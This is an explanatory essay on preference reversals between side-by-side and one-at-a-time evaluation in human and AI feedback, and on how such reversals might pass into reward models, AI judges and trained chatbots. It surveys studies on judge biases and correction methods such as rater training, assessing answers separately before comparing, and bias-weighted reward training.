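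Training the reward models takes more data. Wang and colleagues used 6,766 pairs. Collecting one comparison and two separate ratings for each pair would take about 20,000 judgements and cost around $3,400 at the Mechanical Turk rate, not counting repeats.

### The nearest published studies

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Three come close, and each lacks a different part.

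| Study | People supplied the feedback | Answers rated without the other in view | Reward models from one base model | Accuracy and polish varied deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | No, GPT-3.5 did | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Yes | Yes | None trained | No |

Bansal and colleagues also collected human judgements but considered them too few to train on. They found that each reward model did better under its own method of evaluation, which is the closest existing evidence of inheritance.

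Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on either human ratings or human comparisons of the same answers. On RewardBench, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 percent, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7 percent. This small difference is weak evidence about inherited reversals, because the raters could always see both answers and the team excluded pairs on which raters disagreed widely or showed no overall preference. Overall accuracy can also stay almost the same while many individual rankings change, as happened when Wu swapped labels at random.

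### Adapting the test to reward models

A reward model gives the same input the same score every time, so its repeat baseline has to come from retraining it. Excess reversal is then the disagreement between models trained on joint and separate feedback, minus the disagreement between models trained on different batches of feedback from the same method. Researchers should treat each training run as one observation, because ten thousand test pairs would show precisely how two particular models differ, but not whether the difference would recur after retraining.

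A small shift in raters' preferences can produce a large shift in a model's rankings. If 55 percent of raters prefer the accurate answer in every pair, a reward model that fits them perfectly will rank that answer first every time, with a score gap of log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. If only 45 percent prefer it, a model fitted to them will rank it second every time. Net direction would be 10 points in the raters and 100 in the models, so researchers should report the gap in scores as well as the rankings.

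### Adapting the test to AI judges

Both measures apply directly to an AI judge. To test inheritance, researchers would train some copies of the same judge on the joint feedback and others on the separate feedback, then question every copy in both ways.

Repeated trials are needed because the judge's verdicts vary randomly. For the two small models in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50. An equivalent rewording of the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of the cases tested, so the wording should be as similar as possible across methods. In that study, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority, but this figure cannot serve directly as the repeat baseline, because two random verdicts on a pair with exactly that rate and no ties would disagree about 23.5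 percent of the time.

Ties can create a false net direction. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, scoring answers from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different scores and tied 67 percent of pairs. In a separate test, GPT-5 compared 3,662 pairs that it had tied but where the study's reference standard favoured one answer. It picked a winner in 97.9 percent of them, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent.

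Suppose a judge favours the accurate answer in 80 percent of its clear verdicts under both methods, but gives both answers the same score in two thirds of separate evaluations. If each tie counts as half, the accurate answer gets about 60 percent in separate evaluation. Net direction would then be 20 points, even though the judge weighs accuracy and polish the same way under both methods.

Random error has the same effect because it pulls a share towards 50 percent, but it does not pull it past that point. A majority that changes sides is therefore stronger evidence than a shift that leaves the majority unchanged. Testers can also balance the pairs so that the accurate answer is the overall favourite in half of them and the less preferred answer in the rest. Ties then lower the accurate answer's share where it is the favourite and raise it by a similar amount where it is not.

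### Finished models and questions without a right answer

To test for a reversal in finished models, researchers would train copies of one base model, each against a different reward model from the experiment. They could then measure whether the models' answers become more polished and less accurate. They could separately test whether each model prefers one option when asked to choose and another when asked to rate, since feedback might change the answers without causing this reversal.

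Testers often cannot check a stated preference against a correct answer. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) adapts methods economists use to survey people about the value of things without a market price, such as clean rivers. It distinguishes reliability, or whether an answer stays the same when the question is repeated, from convergent validity, or whether different question formats produce consistent answers. Excess reversal measures the inconsistency between formats that remains after accounting for unreliability.

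Researchers gave six models a published survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household on whether to vote for a policy at a stated annual tax. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in every draw, even at $3,000 a year. When asked for the highest acceptable tax, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, even though the household in that version earned more, at $100,000. Random variation in the votes cannot explain the contradiction, because they were unanimous.

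A tendency to say yes could explain it, because Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first in the prompt. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did vote yes less often as the tax rose. The researchers asked only the four older models the open-ended question, so it is unknown whether the newer ones answer consistently across formats.

The survey also includes a test like Hsee's dinnerware test, in which one option contains everything in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improving a whole region less than improving the local watershed inside it in five of eight scored comparisons. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's estimated values were $919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed. GPT-4o's failures were not statistically significant. Passing such tests shows only that a model's answers are coherent. Sonnet 5 passed every test that could be scored, but its values averaged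 about four times the human estimates.

### A benchmark for framing

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 finished models for 30 biases. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a decision that differed only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, producing five tests for each bias in each scenario, or 30,000 in all.

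The framing test asks a model to evaluate something described by a percentage. One version might say that 80 percent of customers are satisfied and the other that 20 percent are dissatisfied. The model rates each on a seven-point scale, and the usual form of the score is

score = k × (first rating − second rating) / (larger rating)

where k is 1 or −1 and corrects for the order of the options. A fall from 5 under the positive wording to 3 under the negative one scores 0.40. The average across the 20 models was 0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.48, and the smallest Llama model scored 0.10, although that model failed to choose an option in a third of all the benchmark's tests.

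The score divides the fall by the larger rating, so a two-point fall scores higher at the bottom of the scale. A fall from 7 to 5 scores 0.29, and one from 3 to 1 scores 0.67.

The score needs a sign to distinguish consistent bias from random changes in choice. A program that picked options at random averaged 0.01 on framing, because its shifts cancelled out. When Malberg and colleagues ignored the sign, the same program averaged 0.54 across all the biases, higher than any of the real models.

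The benchmark does not compare joint and separate evaluation, though its paired templates could accommodate such a test. It also covers only finished models whose training differs in many ways. To study inheritance, researchers could run its framing tests on models that share a base and differ only in the feedback used to train them.

### How swapping the options can hide an effect

Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests, a common precaution against models that favour a particular position. But if both versions of a test list the options in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will give the same rating twice and appear to have no framing effect.

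Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, demonstrated a similar problem using 18 workplace and moral dilemmas. They asked nine models to choose between options labelled A and B, 40 times per dilemma, and swapped the labels in half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, whichever option had that label. Averaging across the two labellings gave each option 50 percent, which is also the result for a model with perfectly balanced preferences.

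Each model's decisiveness was measured on an index from 0, when every dilemma splits evenly, to 1, when the model always chooses the same option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter under both labellings in all 18 dilemmas, which made it look almost neutral, with a score of 0.06. With reasoning enabled, it did this in only 22 percent of them, and its score rose to 0.63.

The share of dilemmas in which Opus favoured the same letter fell from 61 percent in Anthropic's subscription software to 39 percent through the developer interface, and to 22 percent with reasoning enabled. The index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the change to the developer interface and stayed about the same with reasoning enabled. Won and colleagues conclude only that the low index values were uninterpretable, not that the later ones are the model's true values.

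Picking answers by letter could also conceal a preference reversal. Suppose a model picks by letter on 60 percent of pairs and compares the contents on the rest, where it prefers the accurate answer 80 percent of the time. Averaged over both answer orders, the accurate answer's share in joint evaluation is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 62 percent. If its share in separate evaluation is 60 percent, net direction is only 2 points, compared with 20 points when counting only the pairs where the model compared the contents.

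Won and colleagues recommend recording the favoured letter for each item under both orders and reporting how often it stays the same. With 20 trials per order, a model with no preference would favour the same letter both times on about 34 percent of items by chance. DeepSeek and Opus were clearly above that level, but Claude Sonnet 5, at 50 percent, was not clearly above it. Where the rate is too high to be explained by chance, testers can report results separately for the items on which the model responded to the contents of the options. Those items are a selected group, so testers cannot generalise from them to the whole set.

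## Which of two conflicting preferences should a model learn?

In the worked example, raters who saw both answers preferred the accurate one, A, and raters who saw one at a time preferred the polished one, B. Anyone correcting a reward model trained on these raters' judgements has to decide which preference it should learn. The reversal shows that the two preferences conflict, but not which one is mistaken.

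Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, borrow a distinction from Daniel Kahneman and others. An internal inconsistency occurs when a change that should make no difference alters people's preferences. A substantive inconsistency occurs when people fail to choose what is best for them. A reversal between joint and separate evaluation is an internal inconsistency. To show that one of the judgements is also a substantive error, researchers need a standard outside both, such as how happy people are with what they get.

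### The case for comparing answers

The main argument for joint evaluation is that people notice things when comparing answers that they would otherwise miss. Suppose an answer about two medicines leaves out a warning not to take them together. A rater who sees only that answer may not notice the omission, but a second answer containing the warning makes it obvious. Comparison helped the translators studied by Song and colleagues find errors in the same way.

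Standard theories of decision-making also support comparison. Hsee and colleagues point out that these theories treat even the decision to see a film as a choice between the film and the next best use of the evening. On this view, a person who judges one option alone is still comparing it with an alternative, but has less information about that alternative.

The dinnerware study is the clearest example of comparison correcting a mistake. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one, so offering less for it is hard to describe as a legitimate difference in taste.

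### Choosing between two, living with one

Hsee and Zhang argue for separate evaluation. People usually compare options when they choose, but afterwards they live with only one. While comparing, they overestimate how much a difference between the options will matter to them later. Hsee and Zhang call this the distinction bias.

In one study, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some compared four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. Others saw only one figure and said how they would feel.

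| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures compared | Happiness, one figure seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

*Average ratings from Hsee and Zhang.*

Selling 240 copies instead of 80 added 5.2 points for students who compared the figures, but only 0.7 for students who saw just one figure. Selling nothing felt bad to both groups. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as more or fewer sales, but not differences between something good and something bad. The exaggeration disappeared when they replaced sales with a grade from a professor, which students could easily judge without a comparison.

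People who see four figures on one page may spread their ratings across the scale, which could explain part of the gap. Another study is harder to explain this way, because most students chose the option that other students enjoyed less. Students at a Chinese university chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65 percent picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one option without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a failure rated their experience −0.71 on average, and those who wrote about a success rated it 2.41. The size of the chocolate did not significantly affect how much these students enjoyed it.

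Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, later repeated two of the experiments. They reproduced the result for book sales, though the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

### A rater who reads two answers and a user who reads one

A rater chooses on behalf of someone else, a situation Hsee and Zhang also tested. They asked another group of students to pick the task and chocolate that would make other students happiest, and said those students would never know about the alternative. Again, 65 percent picked the failure and the large chocolate. Hsee and Zhang compare this to lawyers deciding for clients and policymakers deciding for the public. Even when such people mean well and share the tastes of the people they represent, they may choose badly because they see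 all the options, while the people they represent see only one.

Raters who compare answers could make the same mistake. If one explanation has six examples and another has four, a rater may prefer the fuller one, while a user who saw only one of them would be equally satisfied with either. Raters might also favor a slightly warmer tone or neater layout that users wouldn't notice. This could also help explain why style, which varies mostly by degree, swayed Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges more in comparisons.

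Yet a user can be satisfied with an answer that harms them. Someone who follows wrong advice about a medicine may never notice the error, so separate evaluation would be a poor guide to what that person needs. Hsee and Zhang advise people to judge options in the way they will later experience them, but make an exception when the aim is something other than a good experience. An admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential should compare applicants, even though nobody will experience the students side by side.

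Applied to AI feedback, this advice would favour separate evaluation for tone and length, which affect users mainly through the experience of reading. It would favour joint evaluation for accuracy, which affects users whether or not they notice it. Some users compare answers themselves, by asking the same question twice or trying several chatbots. Hsee and Zhang's advice for them would be to compare before choosing, as it is for someone buying a dress for a party where guests will compare outfits.

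### Sunstein's argument that neither method is reliable

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) argues that joint evaluation is not necessarily better than separate evaluation, even though it offers more information. People may ignore an important quality in separate evaluation because they cannot judge it, but in joint evaluation they may give a quality too much weight just because the contrast is easy to see.

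His examples, which Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) summarises, favour different methods:

- **Baseball cards.** Inexperienced traders who see one package would pay more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones. When they see both packages, they would pay more for the larger one. Experienced traders show a weaker version of the same reversal. As with the dinnerware, joint evaluation seems right.
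- **CD changers.** Comparison leads buyers to prefer the machine with less distortion, but most have no idea whether they could hear the difference. If they could not, separate evaluation would be the better guide.
- **Candidates for Congress.** One would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor crime, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People rate the second more highly when they see one candidate, and prefer the first when they see both. Which judgement is better depends on how much a conviction should count against someone seeking office, and neither method can settle that.

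Sunstein also warns that sellers can exploit both methods. When buyers see one product, a seller can display an obvious strength, such as an intact cover, and describe the weakness with a number few people understand. When buyers compare products, the seller can draw attention to a difference that looks important but hardly affects their lives.

Reinforcement learning could produce similar results without anyone intending to manipulate users. A language model trained on ratings of individual answers would tend to acquire strengths that are obvious in a single answer, while one trained on comparisons would tend to acquire whatever stands out beside another answer.

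Sunstein proposes choosing the method according to the goal, such as improving consumers' welfare, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, though separate evaluation can stop some features from receiving too much weight. A broader "global evaluation" would sometimes be much better than either, but is often not feasible.

This is sensible advice, but it requires developers to state the goal before they collect feedback, and one answer often serves several goals. A reply to a frightened patient should be both accurate and bearable to read. If accuracy is best judged by joint evaluation and tone by separate evaluation, someone still has to decide how much each counts in the final score.

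### Preferences that form during the question

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often build their preferences as they answer, whereas the arguments so far have assumed that people already have a preference that each method measures well or badly. He quotes a comparison with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. According to the passage, research on preference reversals best fits the third umpire's view.

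Slovic limits this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and medical treatments. People presumably do not have to construct a preference for a correct answer over gibberish. But they may have no settled preference about how cautious a chatbot should be about a legal dispute until they see two replies.

Even a precise diagnosis of a reversal may not reveal an error. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared bets with a fixed sum of money as well as with each other. In nearly two thirds of the reversals, the cause was "overpricing" of the riskier bet. People priced the bet above the fixed sum, but took the sum when offered a choice between the two. Slovic warns that the word "overpricing" does not mean that the choice was the true preference and the price was wrong.

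Economists eventually eliminated the reversal between choosing and pricing in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to be consistent, but on Slovic's view they may have built a new preference to suit the market rather than discovered one they already had.

Kim (2014) argues in *The locality and globality of instrumental rationality* that constructed preferences seriously challenge the traditional requirement that a rational person be coherent across all decisions. If coherence within each decision is enough, a person could prefer A in one setting and B in another without making a mistake, but a standard reward model would still have to rank one above the other.

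Slovic writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome", and does not conclude that any answer is as good as another. He cites work on environmental surveys in which he and his colleagues compare the survey designer to an archaeologist, who uncovers a value that is already there, or an architect, who helps people build one they can defend. For AI feedback, this would shift attention from which preference is real to whether raters had the relevant facts, enough time and a chance to consider what mattered.

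### A preference that holds 75 percent of the time

One reply is that an unstable preference can still be worth learning. If a rater chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a developer could treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right interpretation when different contexts draw attention to different legitimate considerations. They make two exceptions. A rater with no view may produce a meaningless percentage, and a rater's choices may follow features that a model should not learn, such as the order of the answers.

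Another problem is that the percentage depends on which contexts the developer samples. In the worked example, a larger share of side-by-side judgements was enough to put A ahead of B. Averaging over contexts therefore still requires the developer to decide how much weight to give joint and separate evaluation.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Chan and colleagues found that a person's behaviour can be very informative about their preferences if the observer has a good model of the person's bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot work out which model of the bias is right from behaviour alone.

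They divide a person into a reward function, R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains every bias. If π is what the person does in every possible situation, an explanation fits when

p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R, because one can always define a planner that ignores R and produces π. More data would not identify the person's reward function, since the observer in this proof already knows everything the person would do.

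The worked example has the same problem. A won 69 percent of side-by-side comparisons and 21 percent of comparisons made from separate ratings, and at least three explanations predict exactly those figures:

| True preference | Error in joint evaluation | Error in separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A is better by 0.8 | None | 2.1 in B's favour |
| B is better by 1.3 | 2.1 in A's favour | None |
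| Neither is better | 0.8 in A's favour | 1.3 in B's favour |

A million more judgements would measure the two percentages more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

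- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

A program for any of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. A believable explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify each bias and its strength. For example, it would have to show why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that believable explanations are longer, but they don't prove it.

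They also prove that reversing both parts of a believable explanation produces one that is about as simple. In the reversed explanation, people want the opposite of what they seem to want and systematically choose what they like least.

Few people would seriously believe that raters try to pick the worst answer. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people who agree about one another's mistakes must be relying on shared "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. Ordinary normative assumptions easily rule out such raters, but it is harder to rule out any of the three rows in the table, because each describes people who could plausibly exist.

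Knowing how people reach a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and judge his hand from his confidence. Both could lead to the same bet, but her reasoning would reveal which she wanted, if an observer could interpret it. Raters' explanations are an unreliable substitute, since most people in Wu's experiment justified choices they had not made.

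### Which assumptions would help, and who would defend them?

The least controversial assumption is that a set of goods is worth at least as much as any part of it, because the owner can throw away the rest. That assumption is enough to call the separate judgements of the dinnerware a mistake. It rarely applies to AI answers, because a user has to read an extra paragraph before deciding to ignore it. A longer answer can therefore be worse than a shorter one even if it includes everything the shorter one contains.

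Another option is to assume that raters judge better when they see answers the way users will. Developers would have to defend this assumption, because they have the data on how often users see one answer or several. They would also have to explain why the way users see answers should determine which judgement is better for the kind of question involved.

Developers could instead judge answers by their results, such as whether a patient took the right dose or a student later solved a similar problem. Doctors and teachers know better than developers which results matter in their fields. But such evidence takes time to collect and may miss benefits that are hard to measure, such as reassurance.

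Asking people which of their two judgements they endorse on reflection seems more respectful, but the judgements they reach on reflection can be unstable too. Lichtenstein's student was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which answer to a decision problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Whoever designs the reflection process would have to show that it does not steer people towards a particular answer.

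*Behavioral welfare economics* argues for humility and a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices. A developer who overrides people lightly may be accused of paternalism. But the presumption alone cannot resolve a preference reversal, because both conflicting judgements come from the people whose choices it protects.

Raters cannot easily defend any of these assumptions, because they usually do not choose the task layout or know how developers will combine their judgements. Developers make both decisions. A team that collects only side-by-side comparisons and treats them as correct has adopted the assumption in the first row of the table, even if nobody on the team has considered the other two.

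## How could inherited reversals be corrected?

Developers can try to correct a reversal while raters are giving their judgements, or later, when a model learns from those judgements. Correcting it early has a clear advantage because pooled comparisons no longer show how each rater was asked, so developers who wait have to guess.

### Changing what raters see, know or are asked

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices match the rule that a training algorithm assumes they follow. Their raters judged paths in a driving game instead of chatbot answers. In the game, a vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins and, above all, for reaching its destination. Raters learned the scoring, then chose the better path from each of several pairs of short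 paths.

Two sensible rules for comparing paths can rank the same pair differently. Suppose a vehicle collects a coin on one path while driving away from its destination, and heads straight there on the other. The path with the coin has scored more points so far, but the direct path is better play because the vehicle can still finish with a higher total. Some algorithms assume that raters compare the points scored so far ("partial return"), while others assume that raters compare how far each path falls short of perfect play ("regret").

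The researchers tested three ways of steering raters towards one rule or the other, and measured how many choices matched it:

| Change | Points so far: control group | Points so far: after change | Quality of play: control group | Quality of play: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training raters | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
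| Training raters, then testing them on a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

*Share of choices that match each rule, from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.*

Showing people a number changed their choices, even though nobody told them to use it. Showing people the normal range of distortion figures had a similar effect in Hsee's CD changer study. But the display can only be produced from the true scoring rule, and if that rule were known, raters would be unnecessary. The researchers present the display as a proof of concept.

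Training people is more practical. Ten people in each group learned to calculate the relevant figure and practised with feedback. But afterwards, the group trained on points had to say which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred. The improvement therefore combines the effects of training and a more specific question.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with the points rule by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference. In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place, and the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle would end up. The question significantly shifted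 choices towards a rule other than the one the researchers intended. A developer who rewords a question to remove one bias would need to check that the new wording had not introduced another.

These figures describe only people who understood the game. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment for failing a comprehension test or choosing a path that ended in the worst possible outcome.

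Training in the points rule carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different scoring, but training in the quality of play did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the quality rule, which was harder, tired people out. Those who learned it found it harder to focus, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. There was also little room for improvement, because untrained people already followed this rule in 73 percent of their choices in the new game, and training had raised the figure to only 75 percent in the original one.

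### Raters who fit the model and are still wrong

An algorithm will interpret raters' choices correctly if they follow the rule it assumes, but that rule may be a poor one. People trained to compare points scored so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those trained to compare quality of play rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3.

The algorithm also learned comparatively poor rewards from the people trained on points, even though their choices matched its assumption much better than before. The researchers attribute this partly to which paths were compared. When two paths have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move leaves their ranking unchanged. But that constant can make driving around forever earn more reward than arriving. The data had too few comparisons in which one path reaches the destination early,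 which would reveal the mistake. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

In the spaceship game, by contrast, training in the quality of play left people's choices about as close to the rule as before, but the algorithm learned good rewards from them more often than from the control group's. So fitting the model better was neither sufficient nor necessary for learning a better reward.

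If a chatbot company taught every rater that the longer answer is always better, joint and separate evaluation would agree almost perfectly. The reversal would disappear from the data, but the reward model would learn to prefer longer answers even when they are worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting judgements under more than one rule. People comparing outcomes would judge winning a lottery better than losing, while people comparing decisions would judge buying the ticket a mistake. A system could learn from both. Developers could similarly record joint and separate judgements separately instead of reconciling them. The driving results apply less directly to single chatbot answers, because the rules differ only when a task has several steps. The researchers expect their approach to be most useful for training models on longer tasks.

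### Assessing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues found that comparison led AI judges to favour superficial qualities. They propose a procedure that combines separate and joint evaluation. The judge first writes a short assessment of each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers and both assessments, and chooses between the answers.

In one example, the task is to differentiate 2x² + 5x. One answer cheerfully gives 2x + 5, and the other gives only the correct formula, 4x + 5. The judge reviews the cheerful answer on its own first, so it has already recorded the error when it compares the friendlier answer with the bare formula.

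| AI judge | Adversarial pairs, ordinary comparison | Adversarial pairs, assessed alone first | Ordinary pairs, ordinary comparison | Ordinary pairs, assessed alone first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

*Agreement with the human verdict, from Jeong and colleagues.*

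The procedure helped most where comparing answers had done the most harm. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 gained 18 percentage points, while GPT-4o gained almost nothing. On ordinary pairs, two judges stayed about the same and two lost around 3 points, although all four still did better than when they scored answers separately.

The paper reports that accuracy on the adversarial pairs improved by an average of 24.48 percent relative to each judge's starting accuracy. In percentage points, the average gain across six judges was about 11. That may be too high, because the paper gives two different starting figures for one judge, Llama 3.1, and using the higher one reduces the average gain to about 9 points.

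In a control condition, the judges again wrote an assessment of each answer before choosing, but with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 scored only 37.6 percent on the adversarial pairs, barely above its result for ordinary comparison. It therefore benefited from writing assessments only when it wrote them without seeing the other answer. GPT-4o's results were identical whether or not it could see the other answer while writing.

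GPT-3.5 was nearly as accurate, at 53.9 percent, when it was asked to write its own criteria for each prompt before comparing the answers. Combining these criteria with separate assessments raised accuracy to 58.3 percent. Written criteria may help because they give the judge something besides the other answer to measure against.

The procedure requires two extra calls to the model for each pair, although developers can reuse an answer's assessment in other comparisons. Human raters could follow the same steps, but the experiments tested only AI judges. People might defend their first assessment instead of reconsidering it when they see the second answer.

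If people's verdicts on a pair reverse, the procedure would produce a third judgement, and developers would still have to argue that it was better than the other two.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues leave the collection of feedback alone and change how the reward model learns from it. The standard Bradley–Terry formula treats every label as equally reliable. They give each label its own weight, w:

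P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(w × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

w = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the chance that the label reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k controls how sharply the weight falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label has a weight of 0.95 if D is 0.2 and 0.05 if D is 0.8. When the weight is close to zero, the formula predicts a probability close to one half for either choice, whatever the scores are, so the label has very little effect on the reward model.

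Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the sound one. With equal weights, the best fit gives the biased answer a 75 percent chance of winning, a lead of log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. If an AI judge gives each biased label a weight of 0.05 and the sound label a weight of 0.95, the best fit puts the sound answer about 2.5 ahead. But if the judge mistakes the direction of the bias and swaps the weights, the biased answer's lead grows from 1.10 to about 4.9.

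Giving every label the same lower weight would not help. It would change the size of the gap but not which answer is ahead.

The estimate D applies to the answer the rater chose, not to the question. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Feedback from a rater who avoids this mistake is especially useful, and a method that discounted every answer to the question would lose it. Horter and colleagues confirmed this on a small set of questions about eight biases. After training with weights based on the chosen answer, 54.6 percent of answers were correct, compared with 9.4 percent with weights based only on the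 question.

### What biased labels did to the model

The main experiment used 29 of the 30 biases in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Horter and colleagues reduced each test to two options and treated the less biased one as correct. They simulated the raters by labelling the biased option as preferred in a fixed share of cases. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small base model. Before this training, Mistral chose the correct option 42.4 percent of the time.

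| Biased labels for each sound label | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

*From Horter and colleagues.*

The column for ordinary training is direct evidence that biased labels can transmit a cognitive bias, because only the mix of labels changed, not the base model or the questions. When the ratio of biased to sound labels rose from one-to-one to three-to-one, the share of correct answers fell from 47.9 to 1.8 percent, even though the simulated raters were still right a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning amplified the majority's preference, as in the worked example.

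The drop is probably larger than it would be in practice. The model only had to answer A or B, and it was trained on the same kinds of question that appeared in the test. In normal training, feedback on these biases would be mixed with feedback on everything else. Nobody has measured how often real raters would choose the biased options, so the ratio of three to one is an assumption.

Weighted training raised Mistral's accuracy to 67.6 percent using the same labels. Neither fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 nor random weights had this effect, so the improvement came from matching the weights to the labels. The method also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8 to 60.0 percent. Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

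### How much the method depends on its judge

In the main experiment, the AI judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which compared both options and estimated which was more biased. It was systematically wrong for some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in all, to identify those biases and reverse its estimates for them. After this calibration, it identified the more biased option 82.2 percent of the time.

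The gains from weighted training closely followed the judge's accuracy. Weighted training improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training for the 21 biases the judge got right more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it got right less than 55 percent of the time. Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's estimates and calculated that the weights would still do more good than harm with accuracy as low as 57 percent. They based this calculation on the weights alone and did not train new models with them.

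The paper does not report what would happen if developers trained directly on the judge's verdicts instead of the simulated raters' labels. A judge that is right 82 percent of the time might produce a good model by itself, so it is unclear how much the raters' labels contributed. The researchers also chose k = 30 and θ = 0.40 by testing different values on questions with known answers. With these values, the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the method in effect either keeps or discards most labels.

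These corrections all require a right answer, which exists for the Linda problem and the dinnerware study. But when raters prefer an accurate answer side by side and a polished one in isolation, someone has to decide which evaluation mode to trust before supplying 20 examples of the correct preference. An AI judge would have to make the same decision. The judge in this experiment estimated bias through joint evaluation, comparing two options, and other AI judges have given style too much weight when doing that.

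Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they say their method reinterprets feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who are short of time, but a language model doesn't need them, and users may accept its biased advice without question.

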